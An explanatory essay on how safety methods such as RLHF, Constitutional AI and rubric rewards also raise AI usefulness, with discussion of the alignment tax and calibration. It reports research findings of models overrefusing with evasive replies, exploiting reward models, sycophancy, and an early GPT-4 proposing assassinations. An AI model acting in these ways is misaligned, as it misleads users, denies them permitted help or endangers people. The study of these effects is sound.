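# Safety interventions that also raise AI capability, and the incentives they create

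## How a safety technique can raise capability

AI safety researchers try to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because a system pursues goals that nobody intended. Capability researchers try to make the same systems able to do more. Several techniques that began as safety research have also made AI models more useful. Some people who study AI risk see this as a drawback, because money meant for safety ends up speeding up AI development. Others think it is the best chance of getting companies to adopt safety measures at all.

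InstructGPT is an early and well-documented case. The AI company OpenAI made this family of language models from its earlier model GPT-3. In pretraining, which takes nearly all the computing power, a language model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts its behaviour with a much smaller set of examples or ratings. Developers test the result on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule.

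A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may not answer a request. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's alignment team, gave the example of asking GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 might bring up gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as though it were filling in a random web page. Given the same request, InstructGPT replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back. The difference came from RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which uses a learned reward model to predict which outputs people prefer and trains the model towards those outputs.

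Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should stick to a supplied text, the rate of made-up information fell from 41% to 21%. Toxic outputs fell by about 25%, but only when the prompt asked for respectful language. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

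OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API, the service through which paying customers send requests to its models. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the company described this as the first time it had used its alignment research in its product, and acknowledged that a model trained to follow instructions may also be easier to misuse.

### Capability and usefulness

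Capability is what a model can do when someone competently prompts or trains it to try. Usefulness is how much value users get from it, and that can rise while capability stays the same. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that the small InstructGPT had become more capable than a model a hundred times its size.

Most of InstructGPT's gain appears to be in usefulness rather than new abilities. OpenAI described the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to get at through prompts. The amount of computing is consistent with that description. Fine-tuning the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3 (a petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for one day). Fine-tuning used under 2% as much computing as pretraining, which left limited room to teach the model much that was new.

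The raters' choices provide more direct evidence. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt with worked examples, the figure dropped to 71%. The better prompt closed part of the gap, so that part was not a difference in capability. The rest may remain because the prompt still didn't bring out everything GPT-3 could do, or because the fine-tuning added some capability.

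Although customers were getting a better product, RLHF on its own lowered the model's scores on some standard tests of reading comprehension, sentence completion and French-to-English translation. Mixing some of the original pretraining text back into the fine-tuning reversed much of this decline. The model then beat GPT-3 on sentence completion but still trailed it on translation and reading comprehension.

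Making a model more useful without making it more capable leaves the worst thing an expert could get out of it about the same, but lets non-experts use more of its abilities. The added usefulness can also lead to greater capability later. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) includes two ways this could happen among its concerns: more useful systems may speed up AI research itself, and alignment work may increase interest in building more capable systems.

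### The alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues called the drop in their models' benchmark scores an "alignment tax". The term covers any performance lost, or extra money or time spent, to get an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. A model is aligned to the degree that it tries to do what its developers or users intend. The tax is negative if alignment improves performance.

Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano meant what he would lose by insisting on an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants, if that goal conflicts with having a competent one. The EA Forum summarises his two ways of dealing with the tax as getting developers to accept it, through persuasion or coordination, and doing research to reduce it. Neither approach assumes that the tax could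 fall below zero. The scale in *Alignment Tax* on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, likewise runs from "No Tax", where alignment sacrifices no performance, to "Max Tax", where it sacrifices all of it.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave their models a long prompt of fourteen invented conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate, then compared coding test results with and without it. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better with the prompt, so the tax was negative for them. Small models did significantly worse, apparently because the prompt confused them. On Lambada, a test of word prediction, the prompt slightly lowered scores for models of every size, although changes in how the researchers formatted the questions affected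 scores far more. A prompt is about the lightest intervention there is, and Askell and colleagues warned that heavier ones might still reduce performance.

Whether an alignment tax is positive or negative also depends on what is measured. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike separates lost performance, the cost of developing the aligned model, and the delay before release. His rough guess is that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, far above its share of the computing, because researchers and human raters also cost money. The first round of alignment work took about nine months, and later rounds took about three. InstructGPT therefore had a negative tax when measured by customer preference, a positive one on a few benchmarks, and clearly positive ones in money and time.

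Leike also proposes measuring lost performance by the extra computing an aligned model needs at the time of use to match the unaligned one. If it must always generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. He suspects that even a 10% tax could be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can switch models easily.

All of these are measurements on particular models. When people argue about whether alignment is cheap enough for AI to go well, they often have something larger in mind. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), a LessWrong post, holds that safety techniques which also improve performance are both possible and desirable, and offers RLHF as an early example. A commenter replied that the one name was covering different quantities:

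- The nearest gap: how much harder it is to build the closest safe version of a powerful, society-changing AI than the closest dangerous version.
- The expected gap: how much harder such an AI is likely to be to build if it has to be safe than if it may be either safe or dangerous.
- The usefulness effect: how much, on average, effort spent on alignment takes away from what AI can do or what it is worth to users.

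InstructGPT is evidence about the usefulness effect, where the tax can be negative while both gaps stay positive. In a hypothetical example, the only dangerous design takes 100 units of effort to build, the only safe design takes 130, and developers have an 80% chance of building the dangerous one. An alignment technique then makes today's models more useful, so the usefulness effect is negative, and engineers use those models to save effort on the next generation.

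| Case | Effort, dangerous design | Effort, safe design | Nearest gap | Expected gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the technique | 100 | 130 | 30 | 24 |
| It saves 20 units on both designs | 80 | 110 | 30 | 24 |
| It saves 20 on the dangerous design, 10 on the safe one | 80 | 120 | 40 | 32 |
| It saves 10 on the dangerous design, 50 on the safe one | 90 | 80 | −10 | −8 |

(The expected gap is the effort for the safe design minus the average over both, weighted by the chance of each. In the first row that is 130 − 106.)

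In the middle two rows, users are better off and everyone builds faster, but safety is no closer to being the easy option. The post's reply to the commenter accepted this possibility and expressed hope for something like the last row, where a technique is so closely tied to safe behaviour that anyone who wanted the most capable system would have to adopt it. RLHF made models more useful, but it does not obviously qualify, because greater usefulness alone does not show which of the two designs it brought closer.

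### Three routes to overlap

Safety work can feed into capability or usefulness in at least three ways, and they call for different remedies.

Sometimes a single training signal promotes both safety and capability. For example, a rater who prefers a truthful, relevant answer to an invented one rewards both safety and quality. A developer would struggle to get the safety benefit without the commercial one.

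People sometimes reuse a safety method for other purposes. A script that makes an AI agent think through the ethical consequences of an action before taking it can just as easily make the agent think through the cost. Another commenter on the negative-tax post, who had proposed a method of this kind, pointed out that the ethical check still takes a little extra time. Using the method for safety therefore carries a small positive tax, even though the method as a whole has helped improve capability.

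A safeguard can also remove an obstacle to release. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible, then trained it further to make it less harmful. Guest and colleagues quote a tester of the earlier version who found that when he played an anti-AI radical, the model proposed assassinating named leaders in the field. No company could comfortably sell that model, so the further training helped make a product possible whether or not it raised any test scores. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a post addressed mainly to capability researchers, lists product launches among the benefits of alignment work.

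Guest and colleagues warn that this last route can lead to a "dangerous valley", where a safeguard makes a system safe enough for its developer to want to release it, but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. This can happen because the developer bears only part of the harm that the system might do to others.

### Compared with what?

A capability externality is an increase in general AI capability that results from safety research. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) identifies it as a risk of joint research between countries such as the United States and China, because a government that shares a safety technique may help its rival build a better model. The paper gives RLHF as an example.

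Safety work can be worth continuing despite an externality. Many researchers aim for differential progress, which means advancing safety faster than the capabilities that create the danger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar proposal, to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Guest and colleagues express the goal as a high ratio of progress on safeguards to progress on capabilities. Nobody has a common unit for the two, so in practice people have to judge the ratio.

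Any such judgement also needs a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without the research or funding. In another invented case, a model scores 60 on a set of tasks and gives harmful outputs to 10% of test prompts. A team spends a month training it with a new safety technique, after which it scores 66 and gives harmful outputs to 4%. Compared with the original model, the performance tax is 60 − 66, or −6 points, so making the model safer seems to have improved its performance too.

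But a month of sensible training aimed at almost anything might have raised the score. Suppose that spending the same month, raters and computing on helpfulness alone would have produced a score of 70, with harmful outputs on 12% of prompts. The tax is then 70 − 66, or +4 points, which the team gave up to avoid harmful outputs on 8% of prompts. If the helpfulness run would have reached only 63, the tax for the same safe model is −3, and the safety data did teach the model something of general value.

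Much of the disagreement over RLHF comes from the choice of baseline. One critic of the negative-tax post doubted that telling raters to reward only helpfulness and ignore harmlessness would hurt capabilities, and thought that if anything it would improve them. The response was that RLHF accounts for much of the difference between the raw and finished versions of GPT-4, which goes far beyond politeness. Both can be right, because the critic was comparing the safe model with one trained only for helpfulness, while the response compared it with the raw model.

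InstructGPT's headline results also compare the model with its starting point, GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues came closer to the stricter test by fine-tuning GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks with instructions attached. Raters preferred InstructGPT to these versions 78% and 79% of the time. But the training data differed in many respects besides any safety aim, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of that aim.

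Measuring the externality means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the safety team's work, whereas measuring the tax means comparing two models. If a competitor would have published the same technique six months later, the safety team has brought both the six-point gain and the reduction in harm forward by six months. The same comparison applies to funding. Guest and colleagues point out that companies already have strong reasons to make their systems more useful, so public or charitable money for the most marketable alignment research might only replace what those companies would have spent anyway.

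The answers matter for four practical questions. Do safety techniques spread faster when they also help sell products, and do developers then offset the added safety by taking more risk (risk compensation)? Can anyone draw a workable line between safety research and capability research when one experiment serves both? How often do companies or researchers present ordinary product improvement as safety progress, which critics call safety-washing? Should a funder focused on safety pay for a project that would help both safety and sales?

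## Training experiments on human and AI feedback

Researchers first used RLHF to train simulated robots and to play Atari games, and later to improve text summaries. The evidence that RLHF can make a general-purpose language model both safer and more useful comes mainly from experiments that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2022 and 2023. Most of these experiments compared a tuned model with an untuned one, so they don't show how much the safety part of the training increased or reduced the model's usefulness.

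### How RLHF works

Ouyang and colleagues started work on InstructGPT by hiring about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some written by the contractors.

The contractors then compared answers instead of writing them. For each of 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from the models. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward. The gap between two rewards gives a prediction of which answer a person will prefer:

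$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\sigma(r_A-r_B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here r is the reward, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

$$\text{loss}=-\log\sigma(r_{\text{preferred}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the reward model gives answer A a reward of 1.5 and answer B a reward of 0.5, the gap of 1 means a predicted 73% chance that a person prefers A. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the contractor chose A, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the contractor chose B. In the second case, training pushes the reward model to narrow or reverse the gap.

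Rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, because only the gap matters. A reward therefore doesn't show whether an answer is good in absolute terms. If both answers are harmful, the reward model still learns to score the preferred one higher. The data is also noisy. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training data about 70% of the time.

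Nobody rates anything in the last stage, which is reinforcement learning. The model answers some 31,000 prompts several times over, the reward model scores each answer, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The goal is to maximise

$$E\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,E_{\text{pretraining}}\left[\log\pi_{\text{RL}}(x)\right]$$

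E stands for an average. In the first bracket, x is a prompt and y is an answer. π_RL is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and π_start is the same probability for the starting model, which had only learned from demonstrations. The term with β penalizes the model in training for drifting away from the starting model. In the last term, x is a passage of ordinary pretraining text, and γ sets how much weight the model's continued ability to predict such text gets.

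The penalty adds up over a long answer, even with β at 0.02, the value Ouyang and colleagues used. Suppose training has made each token (a word or piece of a word) in a 200-token reply twice as likely as before. The logarithm of the ratio is 200 × 0.69, or about 139, and multiplying by β gives a penalty of about 2.8. The change is worth making only if it raises the reward by more than that. The penalty is meant to keep the model from producing strange answers that the reward model overrates. Contractors rated the results poorly both when β was 0 and when it was 2.

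### What InstructGPT lost on benchmarks

The table shows how far the pretraining term remedied InstructGPT's lower benchmark scores in the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and DROP also requires some counting or arithmetic. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a passage. "With examples" means the prompt began with some solved problems.

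| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuADv2, with examples | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| SQuADv2, no examples | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, no examples | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English, with examples | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, with examples | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The repair worked better when the prompt included examples. With them, scores recovered completely on SQuADv2 and almost completely on DROP. Without them, the DROP score stayed at little more than half of GPT-3's. Reinforcement learning was probably not the main cause of that loss, since a model trained only to imitate the demonstrations scored 15.8 on the same test.

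A stronger drift penalty did not work as a substitute for training on ordinary text. In experiments on the smallest model, Ouyang and colleagues raised β to 100 times its usual value, but the reading scores did not fully recover and the reward dropped sharply. Continued training on ordinary text seems necessary to preserve these skills. Adding it doubled the training time and reversed a little of RLHF's gain on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the standard format, GPT-3 gave true and informative answers 25% of the time, the RLHF model 75%, and the version with pretraining text 69%.

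InstructGPT is a weak test of whether making a model harmless reduces its capability, because the project hardly trained for harmlessness. The contractors put helpfulness first when they rated answers for training, and gave priority to truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. RLHF made the model better at doing what the user wanted, even when the user wanted help with stealing. When someone asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 produced a list of similar questions, such as how to get away with murder, while InstructGPT suggested wrapping food in foil and switching bar codes.

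### Helpfulness against harmlessness

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic collected separate data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers (people paid online to do small tasks) talked with a model that offered two replies at each turn. Those working on helpfulness asked for ordinary assistance and picked the better reply. Those working on harmlessness tried to provoke bad behaviour, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply, so that training could steer the model away from such replies.

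Anthropic's researchers trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and tested them on general knowledge, common sense and word prediction. RLHF lowered the small models' scores, in some cases severely. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved on everything except trivia questions when the prompt contained no examples, and stayed about level when it did. *The case for a negative alignment tax* quotes a passage in which the researchers put the cut-off at about 10 billion parameters. They explain the difference by saying that behaving in an aligned fashion "is just another capability", and that large models can learn many skills without losing others.

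The comparison may have been unfair to the small models, because nearly all the feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models. The small models therefore learned from judgements of text quite unlike their own, which Bai and colleagues give as a possible reason for the difference.

The researchers also tried RLHF on models that had already had extra training on Python code. The feedback contained almost no programming, yet the largest model wrote working functions more often afterwards. This looks like a modest capability gain, but the code model without RLHF did slightly better than the RLHF version when its prompt included a couple of code examples. When the prompt contained buggy code, RLHF gave no advantage.

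Feedback on helpfulness conflicted with feedback on harmlessness. A reward model trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful reply, because it gave higher scores to replies such as one explaining how to rob a bank. A model trained only on harmlessness data also did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful reply. Training on both kinds of data solved most of the problem, especially for large reward models, perhaps because they can first identify the kind of request and then apply the right standard. When the researchers made harmlessness count ten times as much in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest reward model and 1.5% for the largest.

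Early versions of the assistant recommended therapy or professional help whenever someone expressed the slightest displeasure. Refusing is easier to learn than being helpful, since a model need only recognize a sensitive request and say that it can't answer, while being helpful takes many skills. The data made the problem worse because crowdworkers had picked out the most harmful replies, so the reward model learned what to avoid but had few examples of a thoughtful answer to a harmful request. Using more helpfulness prompts in the reinforcement learning stage partly fixed the problem.

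### GPT-4's exam scores

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives multiple-choice exam results for the same model before and after RLHF. The average score over 28 exams was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after. OpenAI concluded that the model's abilities on exams came mainly from pretraining.

Scores on individual exams changed more than the average, rising on 13 and falling on 15. Advanced Placement chemistry (a university-style course for American school pupils) rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, while microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. Some of this is surely chance. A rise from 20% to 32% on the AMC 12, a 25-question mathematics contest, means three more correct answers. RLHF may have helped with some subjects and hurt others, but single runs of short exams can't reliably show which.

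OpenAI used prompts with worked examples to show the untuned model what format to follow. It did not compare the untuned and RLHF versions on essay questions, because its method for those questions would have favoured a model that follows instructions. RLHF also made the model's confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy, an effect that average exam scores don't measure.

Together, Anthropic's results and the GPT-4 figures suggest that RLHF mostly makes existing abilities easier to draw out. Anthropic's large models improved on tests without examples but hardly changed on tests with them. A good prompt improved coding as much as RLHF did. GPT-4, which was given worked examples throughout, scored about the same before and after RLHF.

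Bai and colleagues found a pattern in their training runs that supports the same conclusion. For much of the training, reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far a model's output probabilities have moved from their starting values. This is expected when training changes the model only slightly, because for a small change δ, the reward rises in proportion to δ and the divergence in proportion to δ². The researchers speculated that training in this range might narrow a model's output to some of the things it could already do, and that new skills would appear as a departure from the pattern.

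### Constitutional AI

Later in 2022, Anthropic replaced the human judgements of harm with a model's. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started from an assistant trained only to be helpful and wrote a "constitution" of 16 principles about avoiding harm.

In the first stage, the assistant critiques and rewrites its own replies. One test prompt was a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommended an app. When the researchers told it to identify what was harmful about its reply, it wrote that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. They then told it to rewrite the reply, and it advised against the plan. The researchers repeated the critique and rewrite up to four times per prompt, drawing a principle at random each time, and fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the rewritten replies.

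The second stage is RLHF, except that a model replaces crowdworkers in judging harm. It compares two replies to a prompt using a written principle, such as choosing the reply that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The probability it assigns to each reply becomes a training label for the reward model. The researchers made about 183,000 comparisons this way and combined them with 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness.

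When the judging model reasoned in writing before it answered, it became nearly certain of every choice, and the assistant learned to give extreme replies. Limiting the judging model's probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked better. This is a strong restraint because, under the reward model's formula, a label of 60% pushes two rewards no further apart than log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4.

Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than Anthropic's earlier one at a given level of helpfulness. It almost never dodged a question and usually explained its objections. The comparison was somewhat uneven, however, because these crowdworkers had instructions to prefer an explanation to an evasion when both were harmless, whereas the earlier assistant had learned from raters who rewarded evasion. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a better description of what people wanted,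 which human raters could also have followed.

Too much training brought back a version of the old problem. The assistant became harsh with people who asked harmful questions, or it added stock reassurance. For example, it told someone who had asked whether white people are superior that they were "valued and worthy exactly as you are".

Larger models were better at identifying the less harmful of two replies, and written reasoning helped them further. Capability gains from any source can therefore improve this kind of safety training, just as safety research can improve capability.

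### Model judges as general rewards

A model that can grade replies for harm can also grade them for other qualities. By 2023, OpenAI had already used a second copy of GPT-4 during GPT-4's training to sort replies according to a rubric (a written marking scheme), with categories such as good refusals, rambling refusals, disallowed content and safe answers. The training rewarded GPT-4 for refusing harmful requests and for answering innocent ones, so the same tool served both safety and usefulness.

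By 2025 researchers were using rubrics to train models in medicine and science. Reinforcement learning works well for mathematics and code because a program can check the answer, but most questions can't be checked this way. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave each training question its own list of 7 to 20 criteria, which a language model wrote using a reference answer. A judging model then scored replies against the list. In the simplest version, the reward is the total weight of the criteria a reply meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

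One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with dangerously acidic blood. The usual formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because rapid correction is risky. The seven grading criteria, weighted as in the experiments, add up to 5.3. A reply that correctly calculates 780 units but recommends giving them all would miss four criteria: the safe dose, the reason for partial correction, the adjustment after the calculation, and the warning about overcorrection. Even if it met the other three, it would score 2.0 out of 5.3, or 0.38. In a case like this, nobody could separate the safety part of the reward from the part that rewards medical skill.

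On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the best version of rubric-based training scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training in which the judge simply gave a mark out of ten. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it scored up to 7% higher. In a smaller experiment on HealthBench, simple marks led to a score of 23.9%, marks from a judge that could see the reference answer led to 31.7%, and rubrics based on reference answers led to 35.9%, so about two-thirds of the gain was available without any rubric. Removing the criteria that listed mistakes to avoid made no difference to the score, possibly because the model that wrote them was bad at predicting which mistakes mattered.

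Work from 2026 treats the approach as established. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes rubrics as a tool for both alignment and general post-training on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. The method has also become cheap. In a training run on instruction-following prompts reported in *Autorubric* (2026), judging cost about $12. The average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 before starting to decline, and perfect replies on separate test prompts rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. A check with a different judge pointed in the same direction but was inconclusive, so some of the gain may be specific to the original judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the rubric score a proxy for what the developer wants.

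The citations give only limited support for counting rubric rewards as a capability externality of Constitutional AI, although both methods have a model judge replies against written criteria and train on the verdicts. Gunjal and colleagues present their method as an extension of training with checkable answers, and they trace rubrics to the marking schemes in benchmarks such as HealthBench. They cite InstructGPT, but mainly for the weaknesses of human comparisons. Their 40 references do not include the *Constitutional AI* paper, and the closest is a later work that splits a constitution into separate questions. OpenAI cited research by Glaese and colleagues and by Perez and colleagues for GPT-4's rubric-based judges. Safety researchers clearly helped develop model judges early on. It is harder to say whether rubric rewards would have arrived much later without them, because people who needed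 to grade open-ended answers had their own reasons to try the method.

### Compared with a helpful-only model

A critic of *The case for a negative alignment tax* expected training for helpfulness alone to do even better than ordinary RLHF. Anthropic had already made this comparison in 2022.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai et al.) compared an assistant trained only on helpfulness data with one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. Crowdworkers found the helpful-only assistant more helpful and more harmful. The earlier Anthropic study also found that purely helpful models were far easier to provoke into bad behaviour. Harmlessness training therefore made assistants less helpful in these experiments, although full RLHF still left users better off than the raw model did.

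The self-correction stage shows the same trade-off on a smaller scale. Each rewrite of a reply raised its harmlessness score and lowered its helpfulness score, as measured by separate reward models trained on human judgements.

How much helpfulness a model loses through safety training depends heavily on the method. Anthropic's first assistant could get stuck after an objectionable question and keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation, even to requests that deserved an answer. The version trained with Constitutional AI became much less harmful without a great loss of helpfulness. Some of the earlier loss therefore came from clumsy training data. Fixing that data makes the product both safer and better, so developers have a commercial reason to do it. Some loss remains when a model correctly refuses a dangerous request, but that refusal is the purpose of the training.

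These comparisons measured what crowdworkers preferred, which is closer to usefulness than to capability. A model that declines more requests may know just as much. GPT-4's exam results don't isolate the effect of harmlessness training either, because they compare the model before and after RLHF and don't include a version trained only to be helpful. The critic was right about helpfulness, at least for Anthropic's models of 2022. On capability, the evidence better supports the view that RLHF as a whole changed little in large models, in which case there is no large gain to attribute to the harmlessness data.

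### Approval and safety

Reinforcement learning can raise an assistant's reward without making people like its responses more. Bai and colleagues split their comparison data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained assistants against one reward model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which scores from the model used in training were higher. By then the assistant was exploiting quirks of that model. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones, but crowdworkers still preferred the assistants less than the reward models predicted.

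Even a reward model that predicted approval perfectly would reward some wrong answers, because people sometimes approve of them. One likely result is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The objective used for InstructGPT can turn a slight preference for agreement among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to correct a user's mistake or to agree with it, and raters choose agreement 55% of the time. An accurate reward model will score agreement higher by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If the reward and the drift penalty were the only terms, the objective would be highest when training had multiplied the odds of agreement by e^(0.2/β). With β at 0.02, that is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Real training stops well short of this maximum, but it pushes the model in that direction.

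The early reports contain behaviour that looks like this, though none of it isolates the cause. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 could be too gullible when a user said something obviously false. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied that some experts think it helps the brain come out of its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this to a shortage of training prompts with false premises, but the untuned GPT-3 had also accepted the premise about socks. They had better grounds for their explanation of why InstructGPT often hedged on simple questions, such as what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. They suspected that the hedging came from their instructions to contractors to reward humility.

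To measure how much preference training increases sycophancy, researchers need to ask a model the same questions before and after RLHF, with and without a statement of what the user believes. If the model agreed with mistaken users more often after RLHF, that would be a drawback of the training, even if those users rated the new model more highly.

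## Training experiments on calibration and honesty

An assistant that agrees with a mistaken user may lack the right answer, or it may have the right answer and not give it. Both are failures of truthfulness, which combines accuracy, calibration and honesty. Accuracy is how often a model's answers are right. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. A model is honest if it reports what it internally represents as true.

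Accuracy is plainly a capability, while calibration and honesty mostly aren't. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time. If its internal estimate is also 95%, it is honest but badly calibrated. If its internal estimate is 60%, it is dishonest as well. Correcting either fault would leave its accuracy at 60%. Recognising its limits can also take a model very little ability. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a small model with no Māori, which can simply say it doesn't know, whereas a model with some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

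### Measuring calibration

Measuring calibration takes two facts about each answer: the model's confidence and whether the answer was right. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into M bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\left|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

N is the number of answers and |B_m| is the number in bin m. The share of right answers in that bin is acc(B_m), and their average confidence is conf(B_m). The Brier score is the average squared gap between the confidence q in each answer and the outcome a, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

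$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i-a_i)^2$$

Lower is better on both measures. For example, a model might answer ten questions and get six right, with four correct in the first five and two in the last five. The table shows three ways it might state its confidence in these answers.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% on the first five, 60% on the last five | 0.15 | 0.225 |
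| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.240 |
| 80% on the first five, 40% on the last five | 0 | 0.200 |

In the first row, confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.1 in one bin and 0.2 in the other, so the average gap is 0.15. For the Brier score, the four right answers at 90% contribute 0.01 each and the wrong one contributes 0.81. The two right answers at 60% contribute 0.16 each and the three wrong ones contribute 0.36 each. The total is 2.25, or 0.225 per answer.

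The second row has a perfect ECE even though it doesn't show which answers are more likely to be wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out this weakness in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, and note that ECE also depends on how the researcher chooses the bins. It is harder to get a good Brier score by giving the same confidence for every answer.

Better calibration can make these ten answers more useful without making more of them correct. Suppose a user can pay an expert 1 unit to check an answer, and each uncaught error costs 2 units. Checking is then worthwhile when confidence is below 50%. With the confidences in the third row, the user checks the last five answers and misses one error among the first five, for a total cost of 5 + 2 = 7 units. With the confidences in either of the other two rows, the user checks nothing, and the four errors cost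 8 units.

If no expert is available, the model can only withhold its doubtful answers. The user then gets four right answers and one wrong one, instead of six right and four wrong. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

### GPT-4's loss of calibration

OpenAI measured GPT-4's calibration in 2023 on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It treated the probability the model assigned to each option as the model's confidence. These probabilities closely matched the model's accuracy before the later training stages, which included RLHF, but matched it much less well afterwards. OpenAI wrote that the training "hurts calibration significantly". Exam scores hardly changed, so the model had not lost knowledge.

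The same training greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. A developer who looked only at that score would have concluded that the model had become more truthful in general.

This result is old, and it concerns probabilities that most chatbot users never see, since they go by the chatbot's words. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite research in which the stated confidence of tuned models is sometimes better calibrated than their internal probabilities. They also looked for newer figures in the technical reports of nine model families, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found none, though they say they may have missed isolated cases. Outsiders therefore can't tell from these reports whether the problem persists. The omission suggests that developers don't expect calibration scores to win customers.

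### Why grading rewards guessing

Language models sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, or hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace these first to pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has rarely seen a particular person's birthday can only spread its probability over many dates, and the one it generates is usually wrong. The researchers prove a lower bound on such errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

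The proof assumes a kind of calibration in which the model's probabilities match those of its training text. A model that learns to say "I don't know" has to depart from that text, so it may lose this kind of calibration while becoming more honest. GPT-4's result therefore doesn't prove that the model became less honest.

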